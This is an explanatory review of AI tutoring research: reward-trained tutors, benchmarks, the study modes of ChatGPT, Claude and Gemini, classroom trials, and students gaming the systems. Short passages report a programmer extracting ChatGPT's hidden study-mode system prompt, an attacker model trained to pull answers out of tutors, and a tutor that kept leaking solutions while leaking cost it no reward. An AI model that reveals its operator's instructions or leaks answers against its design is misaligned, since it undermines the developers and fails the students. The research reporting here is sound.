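In October 2026, Macina and colleagues stopped rewarding the tutor for stating the answer. They gave the simulated student a new problem of the same kind and hid everything the tutor had written. The trained tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, because doing so didn't lower its reward. The researchers therefore added a fixed penalty for every conversation that contained a leak or a false statement. Their largest tutor matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on one tutoring benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 on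 another.

The trained tutor also asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, though it wasn't specifically rewarded for this. But it largely stopped fading its help. Each practice conversation covered a single problem, so training didn't reward the tutor for preparing the student to do the next one alone. To get a tutor to fade its help, a developer would have to train it over a series of problems or leave the fading to a separate program.

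Training a tutor on cooperative students may not prepare it for uncooperative ones. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor with a simulated student that was told it would do best to collaborate with the teacher. When Zhao and colleagues tested this tutor against their trained attacker, it leaked the answer in 83% of conversations, about the same as the 82% for the original model.

### What tutoring benchmarks measure

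Most tutoring benchmarks grade what the tutor writes. The four benchmarks Neagu and colleagues used to define good scaffolding all reward tutors for withholding the answer, addressing the student's particular mistake, asking guiding questions, giving small hints and staying on topic. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic grader to assess whether the tutor noticed a mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear. ChatGPT 5.5 Instant scored 98% for noticing mistakes but only 59.5% for making the next step clear, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.5% and 46.5%. Developers can use such scores to see what to improve, but a student may learn nothing from a high-scoring reply.

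Simulated students are a poor substitute for real ones. Their "learning" consists of doing better while the conversation, or part of it, is still in their input. They also don't get bored or open another chatbot. When Zhao and colleagues instructed a model to extract answers from a tutor but didn't train it to do so, it often solved the problem itself, which few students trying to avoid their homework would do. With one tutor, this happened in 75% of conversations.

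Neagu and colleagues compared more than 9,000 conversations and found that students using chatbots in real courses and on learning platforms were less likely to follow the tutor's lead than the students in benchmarks. The real students often ignored the tutor's questions and pursued their own goals. A student may have a good reason to do this, but a benchmark that assumes cooperation can't show how well a tutor responds when it happens.

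Expert ratings have a different weakness. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), 189 educators played students in conversations with several models, and 206 experts reviewed the transcripts. The educators thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o had helped them equally well to reach their learning goals, but the experts who reviewed the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a bad tutor. The experts may well be right, but the study didn't test whether anyone learned anything.

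Hossain and colleagues tested EduGuard on ten undergraduates, who scored 81.2% right after using it and 74.2% after using GPT-4o-mini. With so few people and no later test, this is very weak evidence of learning. Google's LearnLM team acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how well its expert ratings predicted learning. A British trial of LearnLM later measured learning more directly.

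## The study and learning modes launched in 2025

In 2025, three AI companies built tutors into the chatbots students already had. Anthropic added learning mode to Claude in April, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. A school that builds its own tutor, by contrast, has to persuade students to use it instead of those chatbots.

### Claude's learning mode

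Anthropic announced learning mode in *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), as part of a version of Claude for universities. A student who asks for help with a calculus problem might get the reply, "How would you approach this problem?" If the student has already reached a conclusion, Claude might ask what evidence supports it. Claude also points out the principle behind a problem and offers templates for research papers and study guides. The templates, however, do some of the organizing that a student may need to practice.

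At first, learning mode worked only within Projects, which are saved conversations grouped around a course or an assignment. Students got it through universities such as Northeastern, which gave 50,000 students, faculty and staff access to Claude. Anthropic later extended the mode to all Claude users and to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, where it leaves parts of the program for the user to write. In February 2026, Educators Technology (2026), a website for teachers, still described learning mode as central to Claude for Education.

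In its announcement, Anthropic did not explain how it had built the mode or cite evidence that students learn more with it. The company also suggested that students use Claude for Education to draft literature reviews, work that many courses expect students to practice. The product can therefore either do this work for students or teach them to do it, depending partly on which setting they pick.

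### ChatGPT's study mode

OpenAI designed study mode mainly for college students but released it to anyone with a ChatGPT account, including free accounts. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* includes a sample request from a student who keeps getting stuck on factoring quadratics and wants to see an example before trying a similar problem. Study mode might show how x² + 5x + 6 becomes (x + 2)(x + 3), then ask the student to factor x² + 7x + 12. Starting with a worked example is good teaching for a beginner, but the student had to know to ask for it. If a student just pasted in the homework, study mode would be more likely to ask what they had tried.

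According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode runs on a system prompt that the company wrote with teachers and other education experts. OpenAI chose this method so that it could quickly change the instructions in response to student feedback, and it accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behavior into its main models later, but in March 2026 it still described study mode as a set of instructions.

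The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be the full prompt. In the extract he published in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT has to find out the user's goals and school level, and assume tenth grade if the user doesn't say. It should connect new ideas to what the user knows and, after a hard part, check that the user can restate or use the idea. A line in capital letters forbids it to do the user's work. The quoted rules don't cover what to do when a student is still stuck after several questions, which was also a weakness of the chemistry tutor.

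Study mode was hard to find for part of 2026. In May, the academic Ethan Mollick wrote that OpenAI seemed to have silently removed it. OpenAI replied that users could still start it by typing /study or /learn, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026). A subscriber who posted *Restore "Study and Learn" mode for Pro / Plus users* on OpenAI's forum had concluded that only universities and schools still had it.

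In August 2026, OpenAI made study mode much more prominent in ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings it automatically applies to users it believes are 13 to 17. When study mode launched, parents had no way to keep a child in it, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced Study Hours, which let teenagers or their parents choose times when new conversations start in study mode. OpenAI also added reminders that suggest study mode when a student seems to be looking for a shortcut.

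By November 2026, study mode was available on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. Users can turn it on from a menu or by typing @study, and turn it off by deleting its label from the message box. Institutions with ChatGPT Edu can sometimes require it, but only in regular conversations, not in Projects or customized versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

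### Eighty requests for finished homework

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched the teen version. It published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* in October 2026. The testers used one account for a 13-year-old with a linked parent and one for a 17-year-old with no linked parent. From each account, they sent 40 requests to complete an attached assignment, using eighth-grade problems on the Pythagorean theorem and a high school history writing task.

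When a user accepted the guidance, study mode typically walked them through the work. But it often showed a menu that included "Show me the answer". This menu appeared in 43% of responses to the younger account during Study Hours and in 90% of responses to the older account in study mode. Choosing that option could get ChatGPT to do the whole assignment, although it occasionally refused.

Study Hours were also easy to escape. ChatGPT enforced them by putting @study in front of the teenager's messages, but a teenager who deleted it once got regular ChatGPT for the rest of the conversation. In 80 tests with study mode off, ChatGPT suggested turning it on 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments.

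The teen settings may not have caused this increase, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Two assignments are also a small sample. But the tests still show that ChatGPT will do a teenager's homework if the teenager turns study mode off, and often if they just pick the right option in it. A column in The Star, *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), reached a similar conclusion.

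The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It doesn't seem hostile to the idea of study mode. In OpenAI's 2025 announcement, a director at Common Sense Media called such features a positive step. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, but much of its case concerned how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in a mental health crisis.

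### Gemini's Guided Learning

Guided Learning takes students through a topic with questions, small steps, feedback and sometimes pictures or video. If a student writes "I don't know", Gemini suggests what to do next. A teacher in Sierra Leone described a lesson on the laws of indices, which are rules such as x² × x³ = x⁵. Gemini offered to switch to Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and did so when the student accepted.

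OpenAI relied on a prompt, but Google also changed the model. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind writes that Google developed Guided Learning from its work on LearnLM and tuned it to put understanding ahead of direct answers (Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). This tuning makes the model less likely to leak answers but doesn't guarantee good teaching, as LearnLM's poor results with a simulated student showed.

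Students can ordinarily use Gemini with or without Guided Learning. For its trial in Sierra Leone, Google set up the students' accounts to work only with Guided Learning on. It has since released a training guide for teachers based on the trial and started trials in other countries.

### OpenAI's trial with college students

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from the company's trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI randomly assigned students to one of two versions of study mode or to a control group that used ordinary online sources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries disabled. Students had about 40 minutes to study before each exam, and OpenAI used quizzes and surveys from before the trial to adjust for differences in background.

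Some students hardly used study mode, but OpenAI included everyone it had offered the tool in its analysis. This measures the *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of being offered a tool whether or not a person uses it, and avoids comparing only the keenest users with the control group.

In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. Both versions had a similar effect. In neuroscience, students with study mode scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI says technical problems and difficulties getting started reduced the time some of these students spent studying neuroscience.

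The 15% is relative to the control group's score. If the control group averaged 60 points, the study mode groups would have averaged 69. That 9-point gap would be 0.9 standard deviations if individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.45 if it was 20. OpenAI did not report the effect in standard deviations, so it is hard to compare with the effects in other trials.

It is also unclear why study mode would help with one subject and not the other. The technical problems may have hidden a benefit in neuroscience, or chance may have exaggerated the benefit in microeconomics. OpenAI was still analyzing the data when it published these results, and a full report might provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

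Even if the microeconomics gain is real, guiding questions may have contributed little to it. The control group had no AI, so the gain could come from having any chatbot to explain the material. An ordinary chatbot also helped the economics students in Fischer's trial.

OpenAI ran this trial on its own product. When it introduced ChatGPT for Teens five months later, it cited "promising gains in student performance" from its early evaluation without mentioning that the neuroscience result was unclear or that the students were in college. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial didn't show whether the gains last and is developing ways to follow students for longer.

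### Forty-eight classrooms in Sierra Leone

Google's trial lasted longer, and the company published much more about it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education technology organization Fab AI, describes the trial in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly math periods. The other classes continued with ordinary lessons.

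The students did not simply sit down with a chatbot. Google and Fab AI trained the teachers for a day to give lessons in four parts:

1. The teacher explains the goal and checks what students already know.
2. Students work with Gemini in pairs. One types while the other takes notes and helps to think, and they swap roles in the next lesson.
3. The class discusses what it has learned.
4. The teacher sums up the main points.

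Teachers designed almost everything except Gemini's replies. Before each lesson, they had to set the objectives, write the first messages students would type and prepare questions for the chalkboard. While students worked, teachers walked around helping pairs who were stuck. They also had to keep Gemini on topic. One teacher described a lesson on arithmetic in which Gemini moved on to angles and students had to be told to go back. A staff member at each school charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems.

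Many teachers taught both kinds of class, and all had the same training, so differences between teachers probably don't explain the result. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, tested the students before and after the trial. Half of its questions covered what the classes had studied during the trial, and the rest covered broader material from the curriculum and earlier grades. The company scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

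### How strong is the result?

Students in the Guided Learning classes did better by 0.258 SD, also an intention-to-treat effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so an average student might end up anywhere between the 51st and the 69th percentile. The trial therefore provides some evidence that the lessons helped but little evidence of how much.

Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, calculated in advance that their trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.257 SD or more, and they found an effect of almost exactly that size. When a trial can only just detect an effect, a significant result is more likely to be too high than too low, because the trial would have missed the effect if chance had made it look smaller.

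The result also depends on adjusting for students' earlier scores. By chance, the ordinary classes had somewhat stronger students. Without the adjustment, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.216 SD higher, which was not statistically significant. The adjusted figure of 0.258 SD is the one to use, since adjusting for earlier scores is standard practice and usually gives a better estimate, but the result is not very secure because it is significant only with the adjustment.

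On the other hand, some students in the ordinary classes may have benefited from the trial too. Two teachers said that those teaching with Gemini worked closely with those teaching without it, and the teacher of one ordinary class held extra lessons so that students would keep up. Teachers were supposed to use Gemini only in the assigned lessons, but many said they used it to prepare. If any of this helped the ordinary classes, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

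Google equates the gain of 0.258 SD from eight weeks of lessons with 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling. This moderate gain converts to so much schooling because the calculation assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. In the trial itself, the average score in the ordinary classes rose by only 0.007 SD.

Ghahramani also writes that students who reached the target of 12 hours gained more, the equivalent of 1.8 to 2.5 years. This refers to an estimate of 0.380 SD. The estimate is close to what one gets by dividing the overall effect by the share of students who reached the target:

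0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37

The division makes sense only if students who got less than 12 hours of lessons gained nothing. A student with 11 hours presumably learned something, so 0.380 is probably too high.

Ghahramani contrasts the 69% of students who reached the target with the 5% who typically take up voluntary educational software. But these students used Gemini in scheduled classes, and their teachers decided how often, so the 69% mostly reflects teachers' willingness to give the lessons. Classes averaged about 15 hours, 25% more than Google had asked for, so many teachers must have found the lessons worthwhile.

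### Who gained

Google and Fab AI estimated that the effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. The figures below for weaker and stronger students come from this estimate.

| Students | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One SD below average at the start | +0.06 SD |
| One SD above average at the start | +0.45 SD |
| Seventh grade | −0.08 SD |
| Eighth grade | +0.35 SD |

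Google acknowledges that the trial widened the gap between weaker and stronger students, but the loss in seventh grade appears only in an appendix, and Ghahramani doesn't mention it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in seventh grade, so a few unusual classes could have caused the loss. Still, the whole benefit seems to have come from eighth grade, which is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere.

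One possible explanation is that Guided Learning asked too many questions of students who knew too little. Guiding questions made up 76% of Gemini's messages, and direct solutions only 2%. One teacher said that some students didn't know their times tables. A student who can't multiply 7 by 8 will struggle with a question about how to find a common denominator, and might learn more from a worked example. The experiments on worked examples give reason to expect this, but Google couldn't test the explanation because students shared tablets, so the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test scores.

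Poor reading is another possible explanation. Eleven teachers said it got in the way, and three said Gemini's messages were too long. Yet students who scored higher on an initial reading test did not gain noticeably more than the others. Reading could still be an obstacle if most students struggled with it.

The students rarely tried to get Gemini to do the work. The share of conversations, weighted by length, in which they were looking for a solution fell from about 25% in the first week to about 6% in the last. A Gemini model classified the conversations, and nobody appears to have checked its classifications against a person's. Google interprets the drop as a sign that students came to want understanding more than answers. It could also mean that they had learned what to expect, since they couldn't switch the assistant to its ordinary setting and a teacher was walking around the room.

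Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, and the Gates Foundation supported the trial. Google employees helped design it and led the writing of the report. The outside testing and preregistered analysis left less room for bias than in OpenAI's trial. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Guided Learning. The Gemini classes also had more carefully structured lessons, work in pairs, class discussions and new tablets that made students rush to class. Any of these might have helped without AI. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the teachers' contributions as just as essential as Gemini's, so a school that bought the tablets but skipped the teacher training should not expect the same result.

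### The comparison a student needs

Neither company's trial shows whether students who already have ChatGPT or Gemini would benefit more from turning on the study setting than from leaving it off, because neither included a group that used the ordinary assistant. The companies could easily run a trial that randomly assigns students to the ordinary assistant, the study setting or no AI, then tests them all without help a few weeks later. In schools, all three groups would need the same lesson plans.

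Kao and colleagues studied ChatGPT's study mode with 90 students in Taiwan, too few for a conclusive result. A simple trial that assigns students individually would need about 240 in each group to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone.

There may be no comparable trial of Claude's learning mode, and Anthropic cited none when it launched the mode. The results from OpenAI and Google can't be assumed to apply to it, because although all three products ask guiding questions, they use different models and instructions. The trial in Sierra Leone also shows that results can depend heavily on the lesson in which a product is used.

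## Keeping learners working when answers are one click away

A tutor that withholds answers can only teach people who keep working with it. A student who is tired of guiding questions can keep guessing until an answer is right, switch off study mode, paste the problem into another chatbot or stop. Designers of tutoring systems faced this problem long before language models.

### Gaming the system

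In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues published observations of middle school students using a Cognitive Tutor in math class. Some students asked for one hint after another until the answer appeared, or tried number after number until the software accepted one. The researchers called this *gaming the system*. Students who often did it scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. Gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other way of wasting time in class, such as chatting with friends.

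Students may game partly because they are lost, which gives them more reason to click through the hints. The researchers suspected that students gamed because they felt helpless or cared more about finishing than learning, not because the material bored them. Baker's group later built software that gave these students extra exercises on the material they had skipped. Students gamed less, and those who got many extra exercises learned much more than gaming students usually did.

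Vincent Aleven and colleagues tried to teach students to ask for help sensibly by adding feedback to a geometry tutor. The feedback told students when they were rushing through hints, or when they were guessing and should ask for one. Students got better at asking for help, and kept this up in later lessons without the feedback, but they didn't learn more geometry. The group titled its 2016 review of this research *Help Helps, but Only So Much*. Perhaps the hints themselves taught too little, as the 1995 experiment on hints also suggested.

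### Giving up after the AI is gone

An assistant may also make people less willing to work once they lose it. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who lost their AI assistant solved fewer problems than the control group. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment chance could explain the difference in skipping.

In a third experiment, people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The analysis included 168 people. Those who had used GPT-5 for the first five questions answered 76% of the last three correctly without it, compared with 89% for the control group, and they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Answers given within five seconds also counted as skips, because nobody could have read the passage that quickly. The control group had a sidebar too, with general test-taking tips, and lost it at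 the same point, so the change of screen can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner. After an assistant has finished several problems in seconds, working one out alone may feel slower than it used to. People who get answers from an assistant also don't find out what they can do themselves. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

These people had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved. A student with an exam to pass might react differently.

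In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but one-step fractions are a poor measure of who will persist with a three-step problem. Because people chose how to use the assistant, the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the skipping.

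### Three right answers in a row

One way designers have tried to keep students working is a *progress gate*, which stops students from moving on until they show that they can do the current material. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with 6,997 middle school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who spent one class period watching videos and doing math exercises. The study randomly assigned whether each student had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and also whether the student had an AI tutor. The researchers hoped that the gate would give students a reason to learn from the tutor, since getting one answer from it would not help with the next question.

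The gate made students practice more. Among students without the tutor, those with the gate did 4.6 more questions in the first exercise than those who could move on freely, and 58% of them got three in a row right, compared with 30% of the others. But they gave only 1.2 more right answers, so they got most of the extra questions wrong. They did no better on a test a week later.

Students could keep trying until they got three questions right in a row, which may be part of the problem. A student with an even chance of getting each question right has a 1 in 8 chance of getting the first three right, but about a 51% chance of getting three in a row within the first ten. Requiring five in a row would let fewer lucky students through but would take longer. Of the students with the gate, 37% reached the end of the assignment and submitted its final quiz, compared with 60% of those without it.

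The AI tutor helped students recover from mistakes. With the gate, students who had the tutor got the next question right after 40% of their mistakes, compared with 32% for students who only saw a worked solution. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next right answer. The later test had two questions on what each student had practiced, and the averages were:

| | Free to move on | Three in a row required |
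|---|---|---|
| No AI tutor | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| AI tutor | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The tutor worked better with the gate than without it, and the difference was statistically significant. But students who had both did no better than students who had neither. The most encouraging result came from the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached. Among students with the gate, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the later question about that exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The trial lasted only one class period, so regular use might have a clearer effect.

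A gate can also require an explanation instead of a right answer. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports that an "Explanation Gate" prevented novice programmers who used AI from losing competence. Without supervision, though, a student could ask another chatbot to write the explanation.

### Putting a price on help

Designers could also charge learners for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied 124 American graduates solving logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, two of the three groups could click a button to learn where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each click cost one group 0.1 points and the other 0.18.

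People who paid the lower price clicked an average of 6.7 times, compared with 3.3 for those who paid the higher price. When everyone later worked without the button, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the lower-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the higher-price group and 92 for the group that had never had the button.

This is weak evidence for charging. The researchers used a more lenient test of significance than usual, and the difference in clicks would not pass the usual one. Of the 82 people who had the button, 33 never clicked it, so a few heavy users could have strongly influenced the averages. Charging could also do harm in a school, because lower-achieving students are already more reluctant to ask for help and a price would give them another reason not to.

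Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before first asking for help. Once the analysis accounted for this, the number of requests didn't seem to matter. Nobody assigned people to wait, so perhaps those who were learning quickly needed help later. Still, a designer who wants to discourage quick requests should probably try a short wait before the first one rather than a charge for each. Trials of waiting have had mixed results. Besides the trials on the timing of help, Walker and colleagues describe one in which delayed AI feedback improved adults' code and another in which it made no difference to German students' writing.

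### Telling students how to use the AI

Students can get around gates and prices by opening an ordinary chatbot, so it would be better if they chose to use AI in ways that help them learn. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two trials with about 300 students in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, all of whom could use a chatbot built from the course materials. Before the midterm, a random third of the students got three messages encouraging them to try it. The messages raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but did not improve midterm results.

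Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose about half the students to receive three emails on how to use the chatbot. According to *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, which Gallegos wrote for J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, the emails contained prompts instructing the chatbot to act as a tutor, go step by step instead of giving the final answer immediately, set practice questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. Students who got the emails scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam, and their pass rate was 12 percentage points higher. They gained on questions that required written reasoning but not on multiple-choice questions.

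This is a surprisingly large effect for three emails, which raised the share of students who said they used the chatbot mainly as a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If only those students had benefited, each would have had to gain about 2 SD (0.21 ÷ 0.10), as much as Bloom reported for personal tutoring. Other students may have changed their habits a little, or the emails may have reminded people to study. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, since a trial with 289 students can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or more, or somewhat less after adjusting for students' backgrounds. But some students may have passed the prompts on to classmates, which would make the measured effect too small.

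Guidance has done less in other trials:

- Anand and Idan (2026) studied 179 American undergraduates, most of them in engineering, who spent three days learning about machine learning and language models. Students with ChatGPT learned more than those with other resources. Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a map of the main concepts and a suggested order for studying them. Walker and colleagues report that these beginners did significantly better than those without guidance, but also describe the benefit as marginal.
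- Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students study a new topic with a web browser alone, with AI or with guided AI. On an exam without AI, they found no overall effect of having had it. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from guided AI, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative.
- Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added prompts about study strategies to a chatbot for 241 German students in grades seven to nine. These students did not learn significantly more than others who used standard ChatGPT.

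The Chilean students had to pass econometrics to continue to a master's degree, which gave them a strong reason to take the advice. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so universities risk little by trying them, but they shouldn't expect the same gain in a course students care less about.

### The five-percent problem

Limits on when students can see answers, penalties for requesting them, and guidance don't help students who never open the software. As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Education researchers call this the *five-percent problem*, after a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. A company can therefore report impressive results for its regular users while the average student gains almost nothing. Regular users also tend to be more motivated, so even their gains may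 have other causes.

AI tutors have the same problem. In a Stanford study that LA School Report describes, students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that human support increased use of an AI reading tutor by one to four minutes, but students still used it little and their reading did not improve.

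Teachers can assign the work instead of letting students decide whether to do it. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle school students had access to Goblins, an AI math tutor that can talk with them and draw on a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems and which students should do them. About half the students solved at least two problems a week, and Barshay reports that they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

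The study can't show that Goblins caused this difference, because students weren't randomly assigned to use it. Those who solved more problems may have been more motivated or had teachers who set more work. Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6% of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

Schools can also reserve class time for supervised practice. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) tested this in India with Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons and exercises. The program gave students protected weekly practice time, supervision while they practiced, and progress monitoring. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

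Getting students to practice does not necessarily get them to talk to an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in randomly chosen grades used the platform during their schools' existing daily sessions for students who were behind in math. They practiced for about 30 minutes a week, and their math scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per school year than scores in the other grades. Earlier research on Khan Academy would predict a similar gain without any AI.

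Khanmigo probably added little because students seldom used it. Of the 563 students with detailed records, 96% sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open without a click shortly after the page loaded. The researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

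### Signs of bypassing in the logs

Designers can look for signs that students are avoiding the work, although each of them can have an innocent explanation.

| What the logs show | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several hints within a few seconds | The student wants only the answer | The student will study the last hint as a worked example |
| Whole practice problems pasted into the chat | The AI is solving them | The student has tried and wants an explanation |
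| Mostly bare numbers or "idk" | The student is barely thinking | The tutor's questions need only short answers |
| No messages after mistakes | The student is ignoring the tutor | The student found the mistake alone |
| Three right in a row after many wrong answers | The student got lucky | The student learned from the mistakes |

The time a student spends on the last hint can help separate these explanations. A student who clicks to the last hint and then spends a minute on it may be learning from it, while one who copies it immediately probably isn't.

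Only 14.5% of the messages students sent Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were low-effort replies or requests for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with math, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza. Oreopoulos and Low point out that students may send bare answers simply because the tutor asks so many questions. In the experiment by Franco and colleagues, students who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions but did worse on the exam.

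None of these signs reveals a student who uses a different chatbot in another window. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for such students on an adaptive math platform by comparing text problems, which were easy to paste into ChatGPT, with problems that included graphs. Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. Students also did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests. Current chatbots can read a photograph of a graph, so designers now need a different comparison, such as how long the same student takes on similar problems at home and in a supervised classroom.

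## Testing whether the skill was built

Even students who work honestly with an AI tutor may learn no more than they would have without it. To find out whether the tutor helped, researchers have to test its users without it and compare their results with those of similar people who practiced another way.

### Choosing what to compare the tutor with

If a nursing school tests an AI tutor for dose calculations, what the school can learn depends on what students without the tutor do instead.

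| What the other students do | What the school finds out |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Whether time with the tutor teaches anything |
| Practice alone with a textbook | Whether the tutor beats ordinary studying |
| Work with a human tutor | Whether the AI could stand in for a person |
| Use a plain chatbot | Whether the tutor's design adds anything to what students already have |

How effective a tutor looks can depend on how strong the alternative is. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Taneja and colleagues (2026) in which 124 people with a biology major studied cell division. Those who used a chatbot with text and pictures scored higher than those who used a text-only chatbot, but not higher than those who searched the textbook. In an English trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 students aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered texts better when they took notes than when they only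 used a chatbot, although they preferred the chatbot.

The last comparison in the table, which OpenAI's and Google's trials of their study modes lacked, is often the most useful to a designer.

### Running the trial

Once the school has chosen a comparison, it could proceed like this:

1. Give everyone a short pretest, then let chance decide who gets the tutor.
2. Let both groups practice, and record how long they spend.
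3. Take away the tutor, phones and laptops, and test everyone under supervision.
4. Test everyone again a few weeks later without announcing it, so that nobody crams.
5. Include unfamiliar problems in both tests. If students practiced with labels such as "250 milligrams in 5 milliliters", one problem could use a 2% solution, which they would have to recognize as 20 milligrams per milliliter.
6. Calculate the intention-to-treat effect, so that students who never opened the tutor still count.

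The later test shows whether the skill lasts, but the school needs the first one too. If it skipped the first test and found no difference between the groups a month later, it wouldn't know whether the students who used the tutor had learned nothing extra or had learned more and forgotten it. Graders also shouldn't know which students used the tutor.

### Why classes count for more than students

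Schools often can't give an AI tutor to half the students in a room, so researchers assign whole classes. This makes a trial's effective sample size much smaller than the number of students in it.

Imagine a trial with 48 classes of 36 students, or 1,728 students in all. Students in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and each other's noise, so their scores tend to resemble one another. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. If it is 0.2, the trial carries about as much information as one with this many unrelated students:

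1,728 ÷ (1 + (36 − 1) × 0.2) = 1,728 ÷ 8 = 216

Suppose the classes with the tutor score 0.15 SD higher. A researcher who treated all 1,728 students as independent would calculate that chance alone produces a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time. The correct figure is about 27%, so the result is weak evidence that the tutor had an effect.

Doubling the size of the 48 classes from 36 to 72 students raises the equivalent number of independent students only from 216 to 227, while doubling the number of classes to 96 raises it to 432. Researchers can also recover some of the lost information by adjusting for earlier scores, which removes part of the difference between classes. Google's trial in Sierra Leone also had 48 classes, so its 1,763 students make it sound more conclusive than it was.

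### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known trials of AI and learning, and appeared in a major scientific journal in 2025. The trial took place in the fall of 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven. The main analysis covers 839 students and excludes honors classes, because the school did not fill those at random.

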